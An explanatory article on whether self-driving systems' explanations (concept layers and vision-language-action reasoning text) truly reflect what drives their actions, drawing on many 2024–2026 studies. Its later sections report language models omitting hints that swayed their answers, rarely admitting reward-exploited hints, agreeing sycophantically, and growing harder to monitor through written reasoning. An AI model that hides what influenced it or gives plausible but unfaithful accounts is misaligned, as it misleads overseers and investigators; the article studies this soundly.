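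The layer often identified concepts incorrectly. In a 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 54 percent. On average, the layer detected 77 percent of the cases in which a concept applied (recall), but only 23 percent of its detections were correct (precision). These figures may not apply to the version in *Nature*. According to Zewe, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene, which lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. The supplementary results still contain classification errors, as The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* points out.

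### Three tests on the track

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional test car and drove it on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher also in the car. A screen showed the detected objects, the chosen trajectory and each concept as a percentage.

In one test of a variant of the architecture, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car away from them and switched the self-driving mode back on. That value fell and the car drove off.

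In the car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone, the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop. Removing the cone made almost no difference. On a distance measure where 0 means identical, the runs with and without the cone differed by 1.12 in concept values and 1.6 in speed, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average.

In the third test, the car's emergency braking, not its planner, stopped it for a cyclist each time. The driver noticed that "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent on the display and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The driver became more careful before anyone knew this, which is the strongest evidence from the track that the display was useful.

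Kenny and colleagues selected these three situations because the explanations helped. They don't show how often the display would mislead a driver, which could be often at 23 percent precision. Tomov (2026) also acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an early version with known gaps. A better planner would have fewer faults for the display to reveal.

### The online studies

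In an online study described in their preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested whether 120 other people would learn the same lessons as the driver. All participants saw the three situations, one group with CW-Net's explanations and the other with generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to read. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea, for example that the cone had caused the stop.

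Participants who saw CW-Net's explanations rated their agreement with the mistaken idea at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who did not. The gap was about one and a half times the typical spread of ratings within a group (Cohen's d = 1.58). That is a very large effect, but the task was easy because each explanation contradicted the mistaken idea and participants only had to believe it. They would probably have changed their minds just as readily if the explanation had been false.

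The studies in the *Nature* version are more convincing because participants had to predict what the car would do. The Rundown reports that one study had nine Motional experts and 30 other people, while another had 99 participants and compared concepts with information about speed and steering. People predicted the car's behavior better with the concepts, including during surprising events. The 99-person study used recordings the team had made on public roads while a person drove the car. Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The safety drivers also needed time to interpret the percentages, which could be a problem when a car is about to hit something.

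### Does the named concept cause the movement?

Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of CW-Net's developers, calls its explanations "causally faithful". He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the car can report which one. The architecture supports part of this claim, because the concept values determine the planner's choice. But it does not guarantee that the concept with the highest percentage caused that choice, or that a concept's number encodes only the information its name describes.

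The design gives a reason for doubt, because the labels describe types of scene and all 143 candidates belong to the same scene. If C reproduced the labels perfectly, every candidate would have the same concept values and the same score, and the planner could not choose between them. The choice must therefore depend on differences in concept values between candidates. Some of these differences may make sense, since a trajectory that continues straight ahead gets closer to a stopped vehicle than one that turns away. Others may encode something that the labels don't mention.

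Suppose the shuttle had such a layer with two concepts, and its scoring part multiplied the first by 2 and the second by 40:

| Trajectory | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to cyclist" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.60 + 1.20 = 2.80 |
| Continue | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.62 + 0.40 = 2.02 |

The shuttle brakes, and the screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80 percent and "close to cyclist" at 3 percent. The cyclist value caused the braking, though anyone reading the screen would blame the stopped vehicle. The stopped-vehicle concept slightly favoured continuing, but the difference between the two trajectories' cyclist values, 0.03 and 0.01, outweighed it. Had both values been 0, the shuttle would have continued, by 1.62 to 1.60. There is no cyclist, and the value has come to encode something else during training, perhaps how hard each trajectory brakes.

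Researchers call this concept leakage. One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 so that the decimals can't carry hidden information. But here both trajectories would become (1, 0) and score the same. The designer would have to add concepts that describe the movement, such as "stops before the obstacle", and label examples of them.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that accurate concepts can coexist with misleading explanations. The researchers tested CW-Net's architecture on a simulated aircraft that follows another one. The model has four concepts: aiming ahead of the other aircraft, aiming behind it, climbing and diving. Exactly two are present at any moment. The researchers compared similar moments that differed in one respect, such as climbing instead of diving, swapped the concept values between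 them one group at a time, and measured how much each swap moved the controls. Swapping the values of a concept that is absent from both moments should have almost no effect.

They repeated the test on a simple racing game with three concepts (left, right and straight), of which one is present at a time. They also tested their own design, CCW-Net:

| Task and design | Concept accuracy | Effect carried by concepts that were present | If all concepts had equal effect |
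|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, CW-Net | 91% and 98% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Aircraft, CCW-Net | 96% and 99% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Racing, CW-Net | 90% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Racing, CCW-Net | 93% | 89.8% | 33% |

The aircraft has two accuracy figures because its concepts form two pairs. In both tasks, CW-Net identified the concepts well, but absent concepts influenced the controls as much, on average, as those that were present, so a display of the highest values would have poorly explained what moved the aircraft. A standard concept bottleneck model had a similar problem on the bird photographs, where the concepts that were present accounted for only 41.6 percent of the effect, using a somewhat different measure.

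CCW-Net represents each concept as a vector, or as a single number in the simplest case. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present. The length is near zero for an absent concept, which therefore adds almost nothing to the output. Extra training penalises any influence from absent concepts, but most of the improvement comes from the architecture. Without the extra training, the shares were still 88.1 percent for the aircraft and 87.5 percent for the racing game.

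The improvement may make the network copy the original controls less accurately. In the racing game, CCW-Net's error was about 28 times as large as CW-Net's, although both completed the track. CCW-Net also depends on careful labelling. When the researchers made 10 percent of the aircraft's labels wrong, the share fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent while concept accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so a developer who checked only concept accuracy would miss the drop.

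Rountree and colleagues did not test Motional's planner, and they have an interest in showing that their new design is better. But Julie Shah is a senior researcher on both CW-Net and CCW-Net, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. The results are enough to reject the idea that a concept layer is causally faithful by design in the sense that matters to a driver. Motional could settle the question for its own car by replaying the recorded stops with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero. Removing the cone did not test this, because the concept's value barely changed.

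Even if a concept did cause the stop, the layer can't show why the concept's value was high. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can report that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not how. An earlier design of theirs compared each scene with specific past examples, which an engineer could at least inspect. They trace the error in the cone test to the planner, which had matched an ordinary scene with the wrong kind of training scene. In the shuttle, perception had already put a false vehicle on the object list. A concept layer in the planner would display "approaching stopped vehicle" in both cases, and the engineer would need the object list from the decision record to tell them apart.

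A low value is just as hard to interpret. When "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent, the concept layer might have missed a cyclist that the planner was responding to. Only a separate analysis established that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

The cyclist test is also an exception to Tomov's claim that a concept triggers the braking, because the emergency braking system doesn't use CW-Net's concepts. To explain that stop to a passenger, the display would also need a message from the safety monitor, such as "emergency braking overrode the planner".

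## When a driving model gives its reasons in words, do the words steer the car?

A developer would write a message such as "emergency braking overrode the planner" in advance, but a driving VLA (vision-language-action model) generates its own. It takes camera images and produces a trajectory and a reasoning trace, which is text presented as the reasons for its action. If the shuttle ran on such a model, its screen might show "Brake for the stopped vehicle ahead" as it braked at the asphalt patch.

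Sentences are more flexible than a concept layer because they can mention things nobody defined a concept for, such as a road repair. But a fluent sentence is easy to believe, and the model that produced it could brake for a reason the sentence leaves out.

### From sentence to trajectory

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Developers connect this process to the car's steering in several ways.

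*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to give reasons in words and to plan the trajectory. It converts trajectories into action tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a short movement. The model writes its reasons first and continues the same sequence with action tokens, so every action token can depend on the text before it.

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a single sentence, and a smaller network, the action expert, computes the trajectory. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the action expert reads the values the language model has stored for the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures and refines them into a smooth path in ten steps. In the newer Alpamayo 1.5, the language model has 8.2 billion parameters and the action expert 2.3 billion.

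In *ORION* (2025), the language model condenses its analysis into one planning token, a list of numbers that a separate planner uses instead of the written words to generate trajectories. OmniDrive has no link between its reasoning text and its planning component, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

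Even in the linked designs, information from the cameras can reach the trajectory without passing through the words. The training examples are another reason for caution. For *Alpamayo-R1*, people checked only about a tenth of the reasoning traces, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. GPT-5 received the video and the car's actual path, and had to explain the driving decision using only evidence from the two seconds before it. Each explanation is an observer's account of why someone else drove that way, so a model trained on them learns to write plausible accounts that may not describe its own computation.

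NVIDIA nevertheless presents the text as an explanation. Its *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) says that Alpamayo explains its decisions "to enable transparency and safety auditing" and that version 1.5 has "explicit decision explainability". *Alpamayo-R1* describes the reasoning as a part of the planner that should condition or control the trajectory. It reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37 percent.

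NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods. They consider language easy to inspect but only weakly tied to action, and they warn that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action network produced the movement. Alpamayo has such a network.

### What it would mean for words to steer

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a strict standard called mechanistic faithfulness. They divide the reasoning trace into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" or "turn right". In a mechanistically faithful model, the observation o affects the trajectory a only through this chain:

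o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

The test is to overwrite one step and see what happens to the trajectory. For the last step, the requirement is

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

Here p is a probability, and "do" means that somebody replaces the model's manoeuvre with a different one, z₃′. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so the images should make no further difference once the manoeuvre is fixed. If somebody overwrites an earlier step, the model regenerates the later steps from the new text, and the trajectory must follow them.

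Suppose the shuttle normally brakes in 2 percent of the scenes for which it writes "keep speed". An engineer replays the scene with the asphalt patch many times, each time replacing the shuttle's written "brake" with "keep speed". A mechanistically faithful shuttle would brake in about 2 percent of these runs. If it brakes in 60 percent, the images are influencing the braking by a route that bypasses the text.

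A vehicle that fully met this standard might drive badly, because "nudge left" doesn't specify how many centimetres. A more practical standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but let the images supply the distances. Using the images would also be safer in one respect, because a good planner should still brake for a pedestrian in the camera image if the text wrongly states that the road is clear. A planner that ignores false text may therefore drive well, but its text is a less reliable guide to its actions.

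Text can also correctly name the cause of a car's action without affecting that action. If the supposed vehicle in the image caused both the sentence and the braking, "Brake for the stopped vehicle ahead" would be a true report of why the car braked. Editing the text tests only whether the words affect the driving, so testing whether the object they name affects it means editing the image.

It is much easier to check whether the text and trajectory agree. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: observation and scene description, scene description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs agree. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes if the judge makes no mistakes.

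A contradiction between a model's explanation and its driving shows that something is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the words influenced the driving. The model can compute its text and its trajectory separately from the same images. Similarly, a passenger who reads the satnav's instructions aloud will describe most of the driver's turns correctly, even if the driver listens only to the satnav.

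### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, an early test of the link, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built about 50,000 training examples from recorded drives and trained versions of the same model with different information left out. The table gives nuPlan scores, out of 100, for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recorded drive, while in the closed-loop test a simulated car follows the plan. "Motion data" includes the car's current state, its recent positions and its navigation goal.

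| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning text | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to planning performance, but removing the motion data caused a large drop. Song and colleagues therefore proposed that the text is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan, which they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Adding reinforcement learning did not restore the link between the text and the plan.

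They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement and left the images unchanged. The model still wrote correct reasons for turning left, for example, but planned a right turn that matched the falsified movement record. They found this kind of contradiction in every sample they inspected.

The test also has a weakness. A model without cameras can score over 92, so most of the scenes must require little more than continuing the current movement. Such scenes can't show whether reasoning would matter when a child runs into the road. The result is strong evidence that these models took a shortcut, but weaker evidence about driving VLAs in general.

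Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model uses its own text. Song and colleagues partly address this in the current version of their study. They replaced the decision in a trained model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores stayed at 92.39 and 92.17. But different paths can earn the same score, so measuring how far the replacement moves the path is a more sensitive test.

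### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues made that measurement on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. For each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model compute a trajectory from the edited version. They kept the images, the random seed and all other inputs the same.

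They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate** contradicts the decision using a fixed template.

Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

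effect of edit = shift after edit − shift after paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new trajectories. To compare models, they divided the effect by the shift that occurs when all the cameras go blank. For Alpamayo-1.5, the "mistake" edit had an effect of 0.639 metres and blank cameras shifted the path by 3.28 metres, which gives 19.46 percent before rounding of the inputs. The table shows the same calculation for every model:

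| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 19.0% | 25.9% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Filler | 16.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Swap | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Mistake | 8.3% | 10.1% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning. Removing the text moved AutoVLA's path two to three times as far as changing it to give the opposite decision. For ORION, the "mistake" edit had no more effect than a paraphrase, which is perhaps unsurprising because its planner never receives the written words.

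Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its explanation, since all three edits that changed the decision moved the car's path. But deleting the explanation moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the car would have driven almost the same way without it. The model's own explanation usually adds little to what the action expert already gets from the images and the car's motion, although a false one can send the car off course.

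Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the "mistake" edit. Manalu and colleagues report that the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, which did not include reinforcement learning for the released R1. That would suggest reinforcement learning made the text more influential. However, NVIDIA lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, as the basis of version 1.5, so the training may not be the only difference.

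An effect 19 percent as large as that of blanking every camera is not negligible, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right" may require a shift of only a metre or so. By the end of the trajectory, the effect amounted to 2.09 metres, which can be the difference between staying in a lane and leaving it. The measure ignores direction, however, so a path could move two metres without following the new instruction, and the percentages don't show how often the car obeyed the text.

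### Removing the object that the text blames

In the next test, Manalu and colleagues took cases where a model's text named a single object as the reason for its action, and erased that object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera image. The model then wrote new reasoning and computed a new trajectory from the edited images. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Before choosing the erasing tool, they had five people rate its results, which averaged 4.61 out of 5.

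The new text never treated the erased object as still present, so the text evidently depends on the images. That is good news for anyone who wants to use it as a description of the scene.

But the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it happens.

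The same kind of test for the shuttle would edit out the asphalt patch and replay the braking. If the words "stopped vehicle" disappeared but the shuttle still braked, the original sentence would have correctly described the scene as the network interpreted it but given the wrong reason for the braking.

### Why matching words can have little influence

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with unedited trajectories. They took every scene in which a model had announced a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the trajectory ended:

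| Model and dataset | Direction matched | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo's text predicts which side its endpoint falls on about as well as a coin toss would. ORION's text included too few planned sideways moves to support a conclusion.

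The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo. A car that nudges left around some cones and then returns to its lane ends up where it would have been anyway. On a road that bends right, it may even end up on the right. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests that its statements were often about larger movements, such as turns at junctions, which the endpoint reflects better. A fairer test would compare the path with the centre of the lane at the moment of the nudge. Still, an auditor reading Alpamayo's text cannot assume that "left" means the car will end up farther left.

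By contrast, AutoVLA's words match its path about nine times out of ten, yet changing the words has little effect on the path. The satnav example suggests why. Besides images and motion data, AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as an order to turn left, which can produce both the sentence "turn left" and a path to the left. Manalu and colleagues changed the sentence but not the instruction, so the model could still follow the instruction.

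This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate the instruction. An engineer could do that by keeping the text and changing only the instruction. If the path then followed the new instruction rather than the text, the instruction would be the common cause. The images could be a common cause too, for example when the road ahead bends left.

On the same PhysicalAI-AV events, AutoVLA's driving matched its words almost twice as often as Alpamayo-1.5's did. But after the "mistake" edit, AutoVLA's driving changed only about half as much, relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. A developer would therefore rank the two models' explanations differently depending on whether they measured only agreement or only the text's influence.

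### A benchmark for causes

Text that doesn't steer the car could still be useful if it correctly identified what mattered in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about 850 recorded scenes. It distinguishes objects that affect the car now, objects that soon could, and distractors that are merely visible. At a junction, a green light might be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing could soon matter, and a car parked at the roadside is a distractor, like the litter bin in the shuttle's scene.

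One of the questions is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Language models drafted the diagrams of causes behind the questions, and people then corrected 46 percent of the diagrams. In a later check of 365 questions, reviewers disagreed with three of the answers.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest of the 13 models tested, answering 70.6 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing would have given 45.8 percent. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, reached 69.3 percent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 percent, below chance, although its language part comes from the Cosmos-Reason family. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which can push a score below chance, and Alpamayo is trained to write short reasons rather than answer exam questions.

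Chembu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning contributed to the drop. Alpamayo's training rewards text that agrees with its trajectory, which may favour explanations of ordinary driving over correct answers about unusual situations. OpenREAD, a driving VLA whose training rewards correct answers separately from the trajectory, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general-purpose model it came from. The idea is plausible, but it rests on three differently trained models, and nobody tested it by retraining one with a different reward.

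On average, the driving models were also worse at dismissing distractors than at recognising real causes, by 6.8 percentage points. The general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 6.5 points. A driving VLA explaining why the shuttle braked might therefore tend to cite a distractor, such as the litter bin, as the cause.

Across the 13 models, answering questions well had almost no correlation with predicting the recorded trajectory. Chembu and colleagues also asked for trajectories under changed conditions, such as a red light instead of a green one. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34 percent. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path appropriately in about half of cases. Nobody can record what a driver would have done in a different situation, so the reference paths for these changed conditions came from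 an AI agent with automatic safety checks and are reasonable targets rather than records of actual driving.

### Two answers about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning text directly, and their result seems to contradict the one from Manalu and colleagues. In their test scene, a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. They replaced the model's text with five different accounts, including one about a red light that called for emergency braking and others that called for a left or right turn. They also hid the images, the car's motion history, or both. If the text steered the car, the five trajectories should have differed.

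Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories stayed bunched together even without images or motion history. OpenREAD's spread when the images were missing, and spread further when the motion history was missing too. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's text has no measurable influence on its path. But in the other study, changing the decision moved the path by 14 to 19 percent of the camera effect.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

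| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material for Alpamayo-1.5 | 349 driving events | One scene |
| Source of the images | NVIDIA's dataset, in the model's usual format | nuScenes, a different dataset |
| Inserted text | Edited versions of the model's own text | Five prepared accounts |
| Control for wording | Paraphrases | None |
| Measurement | Average shift in metres | Visual comparison of plotted paths |

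An average can hide large differences between scenes. If the text moved the path by 6.4 metres in one scene out of ten and had no effect in the rest, the average would be 0.64 metres, about what Manalu and colleagues measured. Someone who tested a single scene would then have a nine in ten chance of finding no effect. An open junction with a green light is also an easy scene, where the images largely determine the path. A shift of 0.64 metres is also hard to see on a plot that covers tens of metres.

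These differences explain why the paths bunched together with the cameras on. They less easily explain why the paths also bunched when the images and motion history were hidden and the text was the main information left. Alpamayo may be unable to act on text alone because its training never required it to. Or the inserted text may not have reached the action expert properly, though Manalu and colleagues guarded against this kind of fault by putting each model's own text back through the same procedure.

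When Chembu and colleagues removed the text in a single scene but kept the images and motion history, Alpamayo's path did not change noticeably. Deleting the text had almost no effect in the larger study either. The larger study is the better guide to the text's average influence, while the single scene shows that the influence can be too small to see. An engineer investigating a particular accident can't rely on the average and would have to edit the text of that decision to test its influence, so the decision record would need to include the text.

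### Training the words and the path to agree

Developers can try to strengthen the link between a model's words and its driving through training. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts language and action tokens in a shared vocabulary and adds a captioning task that works in both directions between them. Foutter and colleagues instead reward a model when its reasoning is coherent.

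An annotator first compared the text of two Alpamayo versions, with and without reinforcement learning, on 200 samples to check whether ordinary reinforcement learning improves the reasoning as a side effect. The version with reinforcement learning often predicted better trajectories even when its text was unchanged or worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that judges whether each of the five pairs in a trace is consistent. It learned from labels by Google's Gemini, which agreed with a majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The critic's own balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs) was 87 percent. During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for staying close to the recorded path and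 another for pairs that the critic judged consistent. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that was not in the training data:

| Training | Fully consistent traces | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for the path only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Added reward for resembling expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Added reward based on swapping the text | 43.9% | 4.20 |
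| Added reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Compared with rewarding the path alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but increased trajectory error by about 4 percent. Its gain in consistency over rewarding expert-like reasoning was only 4 points. Most of Pinocchio's advantage came from better agreement between the text and the trajectory. It was worse at grounding the scene description in the images, and the match between those two is also among the hardest for the critic to judge.

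The reward based on swapping the text comes closest to the definition of mechanistic faithfulness, because it tests what happens when the words change. It hardly improved consistency, but consistency doesn't measure how much the words influence the driving, so the reward may still have made them more influential.

Foutter and colleagues also tested the models on 66 scenes to which they had added unusual hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, using Gemini. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on the path wrote that it should slow down but sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 planned to yield but steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake and did so.

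The trained model recognised the hazard and responded for the stated reason in only 7.6 percent of cases, against 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. This 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. Gemini also painted the hazards into the scenes, supplied the critic's training labels and judged the results, so a model that learned to match Gemini's judgements of consistency would score well even if people disagreed with them.

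Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce fully consistent traces and still compute its path without using them. Rewarding consistency could make this harder to notice, because it removes the contradictions that would have revealed it. The edits that Manalu and colleagues used on Alpamayo could show whether the new model uses its traces. If "keep speed" replaced "brake" in its text and the car still braked as before, the training would have improved the explanation without making the braking depend on it.

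## Can the system that makes the decision be trusted to explain it?

A device's explanation of its own decision can be unreliable for several reasons. The explanation may have no effect on the decision, repeat the mistake behind it, leave out part of the system, or reflect training that rewarded the device for sounding right. The device's owner may also benefit from a favourable account. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss another.

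### Why internal explanations fail

The shuttle's message "Braked for the stopped vehicle ahead" repeats its perception error because the message and the braking come from the same object list. Driving VLAs make similar errors. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, and 43 of those contained a claim that the camera images didn't support. In one scene, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. A fault in shared memory could also cause a false explanation by corrupting the image that both the planner and the explanation use.

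An explanation can also leave out the component that mattered. In the cyclist test, the planner's concepts could not account for the emergency braking. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models have a more basic form of this problem because they lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. If asked why the shuttle braked, such a model could give a sensible reason based on the recorded scene, as an onlooker could.

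Foutter and colleagues tested a training reward that favours text resembling an expert's reasoning. If an expert would mention the pedestrian at a crossing, the model earns the reward for mentioning the pedestrian too, whether or not the pedestrian affected its trajectory. Language models also tend to agree with their users. A passenger who asks "Did you brake for the litter bin?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

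The crash of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the owner's interest in what gets reported. The car struck a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. People wrote those reports, but a company with the same incentive would also decide what its explainability unit records and how to word the unit's messages.

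### What language models leave out

Researchers can test a language model's account of its own decisions by adding something that influences its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may be incomplete. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

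Young extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint, for example, was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

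How often the models acknowledged a hint depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 percent of those that cited a professor, and 35.5 percent of those based on an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. No single percentage is a reliable measure of honesty, but even the best model failed to mention about one influential hint in ten under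 the strictest grading.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains mentioned the hint, against 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A device that saves only the answer it displays could therefore lose the most informative part of the model's account.

### Explanations that still help

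An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts the first one's verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

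score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models' self-explanations draw on some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

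However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five of the models making the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although an engineer who relied on that principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

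These results are consistent with the hint tests, since a model can accurately describe the criteria it usually applies and still fail to mention an unusual influence. That is a serious weakness for accident investigators, because accidents often have unusual causes.

The written reasoning of larger models may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring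 through written reasoning to become harder as models grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

### Do small models on devices behave the same way?

A car or robot usually runs a much smaller model than a data centre does, and the evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with between 1 billion and over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified short texts such as film reviews, tried to change its own verdict by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited text. If the verdict stayed the same, the model had misjudged what its decision depended on.

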